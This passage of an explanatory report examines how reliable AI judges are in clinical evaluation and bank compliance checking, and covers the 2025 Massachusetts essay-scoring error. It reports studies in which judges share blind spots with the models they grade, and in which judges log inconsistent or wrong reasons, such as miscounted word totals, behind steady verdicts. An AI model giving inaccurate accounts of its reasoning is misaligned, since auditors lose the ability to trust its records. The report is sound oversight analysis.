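If *r* is 0.43, a perfect judge would reach 0.66 against one doctor and 0.92 against the average of seven. MedHELM used a different statistic, so these numbers do not apply to it directly, but they show that a judge can match the agreement between doctors and still be far from perfect. Testers can raise the maximum by having more doctors grade each text, as the study with seven doctors did.

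Agreement between experts also depends on which quality they are grading. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, an AI judge graded answers to questions about eye problems. The judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 on accuracy and 0.44 on completeness. A junior doctor's kappa with the same ophthalmologist was 0.66 on accuracy and 0.57 on completeness. The judge was therefore a reasonable substitute for the junior doctor on accuracy but not on completeness, and averaging the two scores would have hidden this.

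Clear categories help language models grade clinical text. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an LLM judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories that physicians used, and its verdicts agreed with theirs with a kappa of 0.85.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may also agree with the system it grades because both make the same mistake. Models from the same family learn from similar data, so they can have the same gaps in their knowledge. For example, if neither has learned that doctors have lowered the safe dose of a rarely used drug, the system may write the old dose and the judge may accept it.

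As an invented example, suppose a model writes 1,000 discharge summaries, and 100 of them contain a serious error. Sixty of the errors are slips, such as a wrong date, and 40 come from gaps in the model's medical knowledge. Two AI judges check the summaries, one from the same model family as the writer and one from another family. Both catch 90% of the slips and raise no false alarms, but the judge from the same family catches 10% of the knowledge errors, while the other catches 60%.

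| | Same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| Slips caught, out of 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Knowledge errors caught, out of 40 | 4 | 24 |
| Serious errors passed | 42 | 22 |
| Summaries passed, out of 1,000 | 942 | 922 |

The same-family judge misses more errors and passes more summaries, which makes the system look better. Adding another judge from the same family would not help much, because it would probably pass most of the same 42 faulty summaries.

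Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that standard measures of agreement cannot detect this problem. That is true when researchers compare models only with each other. A comparison with doctors can reveal the problem if the doctors know what the models do not and the test includes enough knowledge errors. A random sample of 100 summaries from the example would contain only about four, so testers should also plant some.

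A judge from another model family may help less than the example suggests. In the study of true and false claims described earlier, pairing models across families barely reduced the share of false claims that both accepted. MedHELM's jury had models from three families, but all three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) were also among the nine models that MedHELM ranked, so each helped to grade its own answers.

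Judges can also share a preference for machine-written text. In the German study, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 85% of comparisons and the machine-written one in 7%. The judge closest to the experts chose the human-written summary in 66% and the machine-written one in 34%. One of the six judges had written the machine summaries, but others favoured them more, so self-preference cannot be the main cause. Pakull and colleagues think the judges favour surface features common in AI-generated text. If so, choosing a judge from a different model family would not remove the bias.

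### The Rwanda study

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on questions that community health workers in Rwanda had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. Five language models and local clinicians had answered the questions. Six Rwandan doctors graded about 3,000 answers, scoring each from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two doctors graded each answer independently and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

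Five AI judges graded the same answers using the same rubric. A judge counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, matching them on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched them on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none.

These matches are only between averages, and a judge can have the right average while disagreeing with doctors about individual answers. The mean weighted kappa was 0.22 between an AI judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two AI judges. A developer who took agreement among AI judges as a sign of accuracy would have overestimated how closely they agreed with doctors.

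A jury of language models matched the doctors on five criteria when the researchers gave some models more weight than others, but on only one when every model had equal weight. The researchers chose the weights using the doctors' scores from the same study, so the jury might do less well on new answers.

The choice of judge also strongly affected the grades. GPT-5 was stricter than the doctors on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. If a health service switched its judge from GPT-5 to Gemini, its answers would appear to improve even if nothing else had changed.

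The judges' main advantage was that they cost far less than doctors. The original benchmark, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, reports that each doctor received about $9.17 per graded answer. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about $0.12 per answer.

The AI judges failed most seriously on demographic bias, such as advice that treats patients differently because of their age, sex or ethnicity. The doctors saw some bias in the answers, but the judges gave almost every answer a perfect score. The doctors' ratings were the reference standard, and some could have been wrong, but a judge that almost never gives a lower score provides little information about bias. All five judges failed in the same way, so adding more could not help.

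Some judges' scores were further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, than in English. The gap grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.12 points for GPT-5, though GPT-OSS improved. Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt and no extra training, so a judge with Rwandan clinical guidelines in its prompt might do better.

These results contrast sharply with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria examined. Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may explain the difference. HealthBench uses specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gives the right dose, while the Rwandan doctors used general scales such as "alignment with medical consensus". Specific questions are probably easier for a judge, but doctors have to write them for each case, which restores some of the work the judge was supposed to save.

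### MedJUDGE's risk tiers and error limits

Li, Akhtar and colleagues respond to the gaps they found with MedJUDGE, a set of requirements for organisations that use AI judges in healthcare. They describe it as a conceptual framework that still needs testing. An organisation first places its judge in one of three risk tiers:

| Tier | Example | Limit on wrong verdicts | Experts who validate the judge |
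|---|---|---|---|
| A (low) | Summarising research | 30% | Panel from one site |
| B (moderate) | Checking notes that a person will verify | 10% | Specialists from several sites |
| C (high) | Triage or medication alerts | 5% | Subspecialists from several institutions |

The principle that riskier uses need stronger controls is sound and matches the FDA's draft framework, but the numerical limits are mostly judgement. The 30% limit is based on HealthBench, where the highest agreement between physicians was 0.73, leaving about 0.27. But 0.73 combines missed items and false alarms into one score, so subtracting it from 1 does not give the share of verdicts on which physicians disagreed. The two stricter limits were chosen without clinical data.

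A larger problem is that the limits treat all errors alike. If 4% of summaries contain a serious error, a judge that passes every summary meets even the strictest limit. MedJUDGE has testers check that a judge distinguishes minor errors from life-threatening ones, but it should also set a separate limit for missed serious errors.

MedJUDGE also requires organisations to calculate how the errors of several judges combine. If three judges are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is:

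*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.15, this gives 6.1%. To allow for a correlation *r* between the judges' errors, the paper adds *r*(*p* − *P*). With an assumed correlation of 0.6 for judges from the same family, the result rises to 11.4%, above the limit for Tier B. But the 0.6 comes from the research described earlier on how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is not a correlation between errors. With the average of 0.36 that other researchers measured within model families, the result is 9.3%, and the same jury would meet the limit.

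Another of the framework's formulas covers judges that work in sequence, such as one for accuracy, one for medication safety and one for clarity. If each of the three is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. According to the framework, correlation increases this figure, but its own formula lowers it to 19% for a correlation of 0.6. The formula has the direction right, because when errors cluster in the same summaries, more of the other summaries are free of error. An organisation should therefore follow the framework's better advice and measure the errors on its own texts.

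The framework also requires every judge to pass three basic bias tests. Scores should barely change when someone reverses the order of the texts or uses a different scale, and they should not depend much on length. There is good evidence that these biases exist, but the authors acknowledge that the 5% limit for the order and scale tests is their own choice. All six judges in the German study would probably fail the order test, since reversing the order of two summaries changed between 17% and 34% of each judge's votes.

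### Expert validation, locked versions and drift charts

Validation by experts has the strongest evidence behind it, because judges that look good on average have failed on particular criteria. MedJUDGE proposes that an organisation keep adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than about 0.05. This rule could end recruitment too early if the experts all trained at the same hospital and share its habits. The framework sets no minimum number of texts. MedHELM had 20 clinicians but still got a very wide interval, because they graded only 56 texts.

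MedJUDGE requires organisations to lock the judge's version and repeat the full validation before any update. The Rwanda study supports this indirectly because different models graded the same answers very differently. A locked judge can still give different verdicts on the same text. When Pakull and colleagues ran the same judges with different random seeds (the numbers that start a model's random choices), pass-or-fail verdicts disagreed 6.5% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model.

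To detect drift, an organisation regularly runs the judge on a fixed set of cases with known answers and investigates if the results move by more than 5%. It can also plot results on a control chart, a method from factory quality control that separates real changes from chance variation. Suppose that reviewers check 400 verdicts a month and normally overrule 32 of them, or 8%. The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side:

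32 ± 3√(400 × 0.08 × 0.92) = about 16 to 48

A month with 50 overruled verdicts would suggest that the judge or the texts had changed. Only 10 would also call for a check, because a low override rate is ambiguous. Control charts have long been used in other fields, but none of the 49 studies tested whether they detect drift in an AI judge.

### The override trigger and audit logs

MedJUDGE suggests a formal review when people override more than, for example, 15% of a judge's verdicts, but gives no evidence for this number. In the example above, the trigger would require more than 60 overridden verdicts, so the control chart would signal a problem earlier. The trigger also has no lower limit, so it would never flag reviewers who accept every verdict.

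MedJUDGE's 15% override trigger could even lead to a review of the better judge. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patient letters contain a serious error and that reviewers read only the letters a judge flags. A sensitive judge catches 45 of the errors and flags 95 sound letters, so the reviewers override 95 of its 140 flags, or 68%. A lax judge catches ten errors and flags one sound letter, so they override one of its 11 flags, or 9%. The trigger would prompt a review of the sensitive judge, which missed five errors, but not the lax one, which missed 40. If the organisation counted overrides as a share of all 1,000 verdicts, neither judge would reach 15%. MedJUDGE does not specify which count to use. Auditing a sample of the letters that the judge passed would be more informative.

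The need for audit logs is better supported. According to Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 40% of the studies they reviewed did not report their prompts, so nobody could repeat those evaluations exactly. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing each verdict in the hospital's record system with the model, prompt, random seed and time.

An organisation also needs to know which of its programs act as judges. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that safety filters, tools that choose which documents a model reads, and programs that route patients' questions all judge clinical text. None of the 49 studies audited these programs. A filter that wrongly blocks a warning could harm a patient as much as a judge that approves a bad summary, so it belongs in the same inventory and logs.

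MedJUDGE's final group of requirements, labelled "accountability", covers experts, monitoring and documents, but does not make anyone accountable when a judge passes a dangerous summary. None of the 49 studies addressed liability or regulatory approval. A hospital would have to assign responsibility itself, for instance by requiring a named clinician to approve the judge's threshold and every change to its prompt, and giving that clinician the authority to switch the judge off.

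## Language models that check regulatory compliance

A bank sends its customers more messages than its compliance staff can read. An AI judge could check every message against a regulator's standard before it goes out. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

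### Why a checklist is not enough

Suppose a bank advertises a savings account with "Earn 6%" in large type, and a footnote explains that the rate falls to 1% after three months. The advertisement contains every warning the rules require, so a program with a checklist would pass it. But a customer who reads only the headline may expect to earn £60 on £1,000 in the first year and will get about £22.50.

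A bank could add a rule that temporary rates must appear next to their end date. That would catch a message that separates the two, but not one that is accurate and so long that nobody finds the fee it mentions. Regulators use principles partly because they cannot list every way to mislead people. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, argues that rule-based programs either treat a principle as one more rule, which creates false confidence, or ignore it.

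An AI judge can read the whole message and assess the impression it leaves, but its errors are harder to predict than those of a checklist.

### A test on two UK principles

Sarkar's benchmark, Principle-Bench, contains 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. It measures a judge's accuracy, its calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right), and how much its accuracy falls when someone rewords or manipulates the text. The main judge was gpt-oss:120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary promotions, where guessing would score about 50%.

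| Method | "Fair, clear and not misleading" (95% interval) | Consumer Duty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting keywords | 52% (38–66%) | 54% (40–68%) |
| AI judge | 96% (90–100%) | 74% (62–87%) |

The judge's lower score on the Consumer Duty may be easier to fix than it looks, because most of its errors probably came from a badly placed pass mark rather than poor ranking. The judge would score a randomly chosen compliant promotion higher than a randomly chosen non-compliant one about 98% of the time.

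A bigger problem is that the same model wrote the promotions and judged them. It wrote each one to fit a verdict chosen in advance, and that verdict served as the reference standard. No outside expert checked the labels. The 96% may partly reflect the model's consistency between writing misleading promotions and judging them.

Sarkar ran a second judge from another model family. Agreement between the two judges was somewhat reassuring on "fair, clear and not misleading" (kappa 0.85) but much lower on the Consumer Duty (0.49), so the choice of judge matters here, as it did in the Rwanda study.

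The judge's confidence scores were unreliable until Sarkar corrected them. The average gap between stated confidence and actual results was 22 to 27 percentage points. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 messages without review because the judge rates each as 95% likely to comply. The bank would expect about 50 non-compliant messages, but if the judge were overconfident by 22 points, there would be about 270.

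The correction, called Platt scaling, converts the raw score into a more realistic probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × raw score + *b*))

The tester chooses *a* and *b* to fit cases with known answers. Sarkar used 20 promotions for this, and the gap on other promotions fell to between 4 and 10 points. A bank would need to repeat the correction with its own messages, because crypto promotions may differ from letters about mortgages.

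Sarkar also argues that a regulator needs reasons it can reproduce and contest, and that a judge's written explanation does not meet this standard. His alternative, CECA, scores a message by its similarity to stored examples of good and bad promotions. Anyone can remove an example and recalculate the score exactly. But the versions he tested were at best slightly better than guessing, so their exact explanations would be of little use to a bank.

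A combined system used the keyword method for the clear cases and sent the rest, 89% of the total, to the judge. This saved little work, and the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the judge alone.

A language model that checks a bank's promotions for compliance could do much worse on those deliberately worded to look compliant, so the bank should test for this separately.

### Small judges and the order of questions

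Some banks may not want to send customer messages to an outside AI company. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small AI judges that ran on a laptop. The judges are part of GovLLM, an open-source tool that scores a chatbot's answers against European and French rules and guidance.

The test had 49 cases covering five criteria, including data privacy and transparency. Each case consisted of a user's request and a chatbot's answer. For each case, the judge answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot had acknowledged its limits. Dussert then repeated the test with the questions in two other orders. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected answer.

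| Judge | Parameters | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 3.8 billion | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3 | 4 billion | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral | 7 billion | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Random guessing would average 50%, so even the best of these judges is too weak to approve messages alone. The largest model performed worst. A bank that tested only for consistency might still have chosen it, because its score was the only one that never changed with the order of the questions, and its written reasons nearly always matched its scores.

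The order of the questions mattered much more for individual criteria. When Dussert shuffled the questions, phi4-mini's score on data privacy fell by 25 percentage points, from 31 correct answers out of 40 to 21. Reversing the order had slightly improved that score, so a bank that tested only the reversed order would have missed the problem. Asking each question in a separate prompt would avoid the problem, but the bank would have to run the judge four times as often.

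No judge was best on every criterion, so Dussert calculated the score for a panel in which each criterion went to the judge that had done best on it. The panel scored 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for phi4-mini alone and 61.8% for an average of all four judges.

The evidence that specialisation helps is weak, because Dussert chose the specialists and scored the panel on the same 49 cases. Nearly all of the gain came from transparency, where Dussert replaced phi4-mini with qwen3 based on ten cases. Dussert estimates a margin of error of plus or minus 15 to 30 points for a single criterion. Larger models would probably do better.

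GovLLM also treats disagreement between judges as a sign that a person should decide. This is sensible, since averaging the verdicts would hide the disagreement, but Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the hard cases. The idea also conflicts with specialisation, because a criterion handled by only one judge has no second verdict to compare. A bank that wants this signal would need to run at least two judges on the same question. Even then, judges with shared blind spots would agree on a wrong answer.

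### Constant verdicts with changing reasons

A compliance department also needs a record of why it approved a message. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether judges give the same reason each time they give the same verdict. Shergadwala works for Workday, which makes human resources software, and used invented performance reviews and career statements instead of bank messages.

Four models wrote 320 texts from 80 made-up employee profiles. Each model then judged every text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 judgements. For each judgement, the model answered a list of yes-or-no questions and briefly justified every answer. Shergadwala set the models to vary their output as little as possible.

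On average, a judge repeated its verdict more than 99% of the time. The reasons were much less stable. This table shows the share of runs that gave the most common reason:

| Question | Runs with the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Is the review within 200 words? | 19% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | 47% |
| Is the review's tone constructive? | 71% |
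| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

Judges did well when they could point to a specific item in the text, such as a project. They did worst at counting words, where the same judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. The program that grouped the judges' reasons used a strict test of similarity, so differences in wording may explain some of the low figures for tone, but not the differing word counts.

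Suppose a bank limits a product summary to 200 words, and the AI judge passes one with 206, recording a count of 192. Shergadwala calls this kind of record a "corrupted" audit trail. An auditor who reads the log sees a precise number and has no obvious reason to doubt it. If the verdict had changed from run to run, someone would have noticed a problem.

The study measured stability, not accuracy, and many of the verdicts may have been right even though the reasons for them changed. The models it tested are also old now. But Dussert found a related fault in small judge models, which sometimes wrote that an answer failed a requirement and then marked it as compliant. Both findings support Drapeau's warning, in the debate over Annex 22, about relying on a model's explanation of its answer.

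### Controls for the bank's judge

Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for everything that code can check. In the savings example, a program could count the words, confirm that the rate matches the bank's product database, and check that the end date and required warning appear. These checks take little computation and give the same answer every time.

The AI judge would handle what remains, preferably by answering narrow questions, such as whether a customer who read only the headline would know that the rate is temporary. The bank should test its judge on each question separately. It should also keep one question about the overall impression, because a message can pass every narrow question and still mislead.

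The bank would send uncertain cases to a person. It can identify them by a corrected confidence score, disagreement between two judges, or both. As with side-effect reports, staff would also need to read a random sample of the cases the judge passes.

The last control is to test the logged reasons against the message. The bank could require the judge to quote the passage that supports each verdict, and a program could confirm that the quotation appears in the message. This would catch invented quotations, but a reviewer would still have to check a sample to see whether the real ones support the verdicts. A program could also flag any entry that has a pass verdict but describes a fault in its reason. Dussert's version of this check raised false alarms over harmless phrases such as "no unexplained acronyms", so a person should review the flags before anyone acts on them.

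### Who is responsible in a bank

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists AI judges in its AI governance framework as a way to detect problems in another AI's output. It advises firms to calibrate the judge against human experts and to have people review the cases the judge flags, those on which it has low confidence, and a random sample of those it passes.

These are sensible controls, but the framework gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. It also assigns "final accountability for system performance" to humans without specifying which ones. A bank that adopted the entry as written would still have to decide who approves the pass mark and who can switch the judge off.

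For 15 years, SR 11-7 was US banking regulators' main guidance on the risks of relying on models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its own risk management. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software but covers statistical models and other kinds of AI. A bank that replaced a statistical classifier with an AI judge would therefore move from a tool the guidance covers to one it doesn't, even if both did the same job.

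The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices caused by poor model management.

Its principles would suit an AI judge anyway. The most useful is "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. The guidance also recommends naming who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring. Internal audit generally checks whether these arrangements work and does not repeat the tests. If a vendor supplies the model, the bank may not see its code or data, but should still validate the model and monitor its results.

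The head of compliance could be responsible for the message checker and its pass mark, a separate team could test the checker, and internal audit could examine the records. The marketing department should not control the pass mark, since marketing benefits when more messages go out.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but wrong not to replace it. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test, monitor and challenge generative AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

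Regulators have since filled part of the gap. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the government's new term for AI.

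The OCC's framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. It suggests that examiners consider what would happen if a system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced the technology is. The OCC notes that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By this logic, a judge that blocks or releases messages by itself needs stronger controls than one that advises a compliance officer.

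Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework suggests that banks identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. The framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves a bank's existing legal duties unchanged. A bank that sends a misleading message therefore cannot rely on an AI judge's approval as a defence.

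### The objection that the checker shares the fault

Critics argue that automated oversight depends on the same unreliable technology it is meant to control. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that companies buy AI tools to check AI output because people cannot keep up with the volume. It adds that these tools often run on the same or similar models as the systems they check and may share their failures. In its account, the tools still produce clean compliance reports, which companies show to regulators as evidence of care, although nobody has checked whether the reports are true.

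The post compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and regulators accepted the ratings in place of independent judgement. A bank could create a similar conflict of interest by choosing whichever judge passes the most messages.

In its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, the vendor Certavixx Technologies warns that effective challenge disappears when a checker shares models, data or dependencies with the system it checks, unless the checker is structurally independent and has its own controls. It adds that banks and supervisors could learn more from continuous checks than from periodic document reviews. Vendors have an interest in that conclusion, but an AI judge that reads every message could find problems that a small manual sample would miss.

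The objection applies strongly to a bank that uses one model to write messages and a similar one to approve them, with nobody reading the results. It applies less to the controls described above, because a program that compares an interest rate with a database does not share a language model's faults. The post also overgeneralizes when it concludes from one law firm's failure to catch invented citations that no human review can work. Reviewers miss errors, but a bank can measure how often by planting some in the messages they review.

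The best response is to collect evidence from outside the automated review process. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes. For customer messages, the bank could examine complaints, or show customers a sample of approved messages and ask what they understood. If many of them think the savings account pays 6% for a full year, the bank should withdraw the message and add it to the judge's test cases.

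## The Massachusetts essay-scoring error of 2025

Outside evidence can reveal faults that an automated process and its own controls miss. In July 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' essays did not match their scores. The essays came from the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's annual school tests, and a computer had scored them. The teacher's report led to the correction of about 1,400 scores.

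Massachusetts had been looking into automated scoring since 2018. Riley (2018) told the state's education board in *Preliminary Information on Automated Test Scoring* that automated scoring could deliver results sooner and might eventually save a lot of money.

### What the teacher found

The Reilly Elementary School teacher alerted the principal and district leaders in mid-July. Assistant Superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge regraded three essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven points, and she gave it six.

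After the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) learned of the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The score distributions in randomly selected batches were also reviewed again. DESE says the problem was fixed in early August.

The department put the total at roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.19%) in 145 districts, and GovTech was still reporting that number in March 2026. The department also gave an average of one or two affected students per district, but 1,400 essays in 145 districts is almost ten per district. It may have meant one or two per school.

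DESE gave these figures in September, after the television station NBC10 reported the error. Families usually receive full score reports in the fall, so most probably never saw a wrong score. Boston.com's account does not mention a separate notice to affected families.

### How the program scores an essay

The most detailed description of the scoring is in the *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), by Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education. Rhode Island uses the same tests as Massachusetts under the name RICAS. According to the report, the two states used identical scoring procedures and pooled their students' answers. Another company, Measurement Incorporated, scored the essays with the program Project Essay Grade (PEG). PEG, which news reports called AI, is a statistical model trained on essays that people had scored, not a chatbot.

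For each essay question, the company aimed to collect 2,000 human-scored essays, with at least 200 at each score. PEG turns an essay into about 850 numbers, from simple ones such as the word count or the number of spelling errors to others that represent patterns of style. It tries hundreds of algorithms for predicting the human scores, and the final score is a weighted sum of the best algorithms' predictions. Each question has one model for the development of ideas and another for grammar and other conventions.

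In *Statement from Les Perelman, Ph.D., to MA BESE on “Automated Test Scoring”*, Perelman objected that such programs do not understand meaning and only count proxies, such as length as a sign of well-developed ideas. PEG does count words. Close agreement with human readers partly answers his objection by showing that the proxies track quality in ordinary essays, but it does not show whether they still would once students learn to write long, empty ones.

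Measurement Incorporated tested each model on about 300 essays held out of training. To pass, a model needed a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.65 with human scores, and that figure had to be within 0.10 of the kappa between two human scorers. The 20 models put into use scored between 0.79 and 0.94, and half of them agreed with human scores more closely than two human scorers agreed with each other. The model that fell furthest below human agreement scored 0.80, compared with 0.89 between two human scorers.

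The company also checked whether the models were unfair to particular groups of students, but it accepted groups with as few as ten essays. With ten essays, a difference would have to be roughly three times the company's warning limit to be statistically significant. The main accuracy results are still good evidence about the models, but the company ran these tests before live scoring began, so they could not reveal a fault that arose later.

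### What may have gone wrong

DESE described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue". The Rhode Island report suggests one way a good essay could receive a zero. If the essay field is empty, PEG automatically records the answer as blank, and this is its only warning flag that never sends the essay to a person. A fault that lost the text during processing could therefore produce a blank, and presumably a zero, without anyone reading the essay. Rhode Island also moved to new testing and scoring platforms that year, which makes such a fault more plausible.

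That would not explain the other two Lowell essays, which were off by only one and two points. ClassCloud (2026), an AI company's newsletter for schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the program took off points without good reason, for instance when students quoted a passage without quotation marks. If so, the fault lay instead in how the model graded, and it would probably have affected many more than 1,400 essays. The newsletter is a weak source, and DESE could settle the question by publishing the cause.

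### Who read the essays a second time

According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a human gives a second score to 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. In grade 10, every essay receives both a machine score and a human one.

The Rhode Island report describes a different arrangement for grades 3 to 8. People scored the essays that PEG had flagged, for example as off-topic, and the 10% for which its confidence was lowest. This produced no pairs of human and machine scores to compare. Massachusetts may have run an extra check that the report leaves out, but this is hard to reconcile with identical procedures and pooled answers.

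A random 10% sample would include about a tenth of the wrong scores, whatever their cause, while a sample of the least confident scores would miss any wrong scores the program was confident about. Without human and program scores for the same essays, the company also could not have noticed that people were disagreeing with the program more often than usual.

Texas uses both kinds of check. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a random sample for measuring accuracy and a separate process that sends low-confidence answers to people. The program did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that this process identifies hard cases.

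### What a random sample can find

If a share *p* of scores is wrong and a reader checks *n* essays at random, then:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of scores are wrong, a reader who checks 300 scores has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one error. This assumes that the reader recognises every wrong score. A reader who recognises 80% of them would need about 373 checks for the same chance, and one who can see the machine's score may miss more errors because of automation bias.

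The Massachusetts error rate was 0.19%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 essays has only a 43% chance of including at least one wrong score, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,600 essays. But if the second reads were a random tenth of the 750,000 essays, the sample of 75,000 was easily large enough, since it would have included about 140 of the wrong scores.

Noticing that something unusual has happened is harder, because people often disagree about scores even when nothing has gone wrong. When two people scored the same short grade 3 reading answers, they differed by more than one point on 3.2% of them. At that rate, 75,000 second reads would produce 2,400 large disagreements in a normal year. The fault would have added at most 140, an increase of about 6%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a slightly harder question.

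A reader who finds a good essay with a zero also cannot tell from the score alone whether the program misjudged the essay, lost the text or attached another student's score. Someone has to look up how the system processed that essay and then check others processed the same way.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of the essays might not be enough. Doubling the share would correct more individual scores but would also double the ordinary disagreements. Sorting the disagreements by time and batch would help more in finding a fault like this one.

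### Sampling by batch or by score

Suppose that a program scores 100,000 essays in 200 batches of 500. A fault in one batch gives zeros to 200 good essays, so 0.2% of all scores are wrong, about the same rate as in Massachusetts. A random sample of 300 essays has a 55% chance of missing the fault entirely. A stratified sample, which takes a set number of essays from each group, can do better if the groups are well chosen:

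| Sampling plan | Essays to read for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all essays | about 1,500 |
| Six essays from every batch | 1,200 |
| Random sample of essays scored zero | 74 |

Sampling every batch saves only a fifth of the work, but it guarantees that no batch goes unchecked. It should also find two or three errors in the faulty batch, which would help identify the cause. The last plan assumes that another 4,800 essays were correctly given zeros, so 4% of the zeros are wrong. It takes by far the least work, but it would miss a fault that takes only one or two points off each essay, as happened to two of the three essays in Lowell. As with side-effect reports, an auditor would also need a random sample of the other essays.

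Checking score distributions doesn't require anyone to read the essays. In this example, a normal batch has about 24 zeros and the faulty one has 224, a difference a computer could flag within seconds. The check has to cover each batch separately, because the statewide share of zeros would rise only from 4.8% to 5.0%.

How the auditor groups the essays also matters. The Massachusetts errors averaged fewer than ten per affected district, so a comparison of districts would have shown little. If the fault was temporary, as DESE said, grouping the essays by the hour when the program scored them might have made it obvious. The recheck covered only randomly selected batches, although a computer could compare every batch at almost no extra cost.

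Connecticut caught a much larger scoring error in this way two decades earlier. *Connecticut Tests Delayed By Scoring Glitches* (Archer, 2004) reports that state officials noticed that the first results did not fit an earlier pilot of the same exams. The contractor, CTB/McGraw-Hill, then had to rescore the written answers of some 120,000 students.

The comparison needs a suitable baseline. A review by NZCER (2026) found that the New Zealand exam authority's scoring program was comparable with human markers but gave a narrower spread of scores. A batch scored by such a program could look abnormal next to human scores from an earlier year even if nothing was wrong.

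### The teacher as auditor

DESE sends preliminary results to districts partly so that schools can report errors. In June, *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (Cullen and Kelley, 2025) explained to schools how to open their data and report discrepancies. This check was the state's last control, and it worked in the sense that it led to corrections before the usual date for family reports.

Relying on teachers to catch scoring errors is a fragile control, though. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists a reporting window from 6 to 11 August, when many teachers are on holiday. The Lowell teacher reported the problem in July, probably from the early data. Teachers can also check only the essays they can see, and Rhode Island's preliminary reports show only those for questions the state has released. A missing point would also be much harder to spot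 than a zero for a good essay.

### Who was responsible

DESE commits on its scoring page to monitoring all scoring, human and automated, so it shares responsibility for the missed fault even though it did not run the program. Cognia held the contract, investigated the fault and arranged the rescoring. Measurement Incorporated ran PEG and supervised the human scorers, but DESE has not said publicly which company's system failed.

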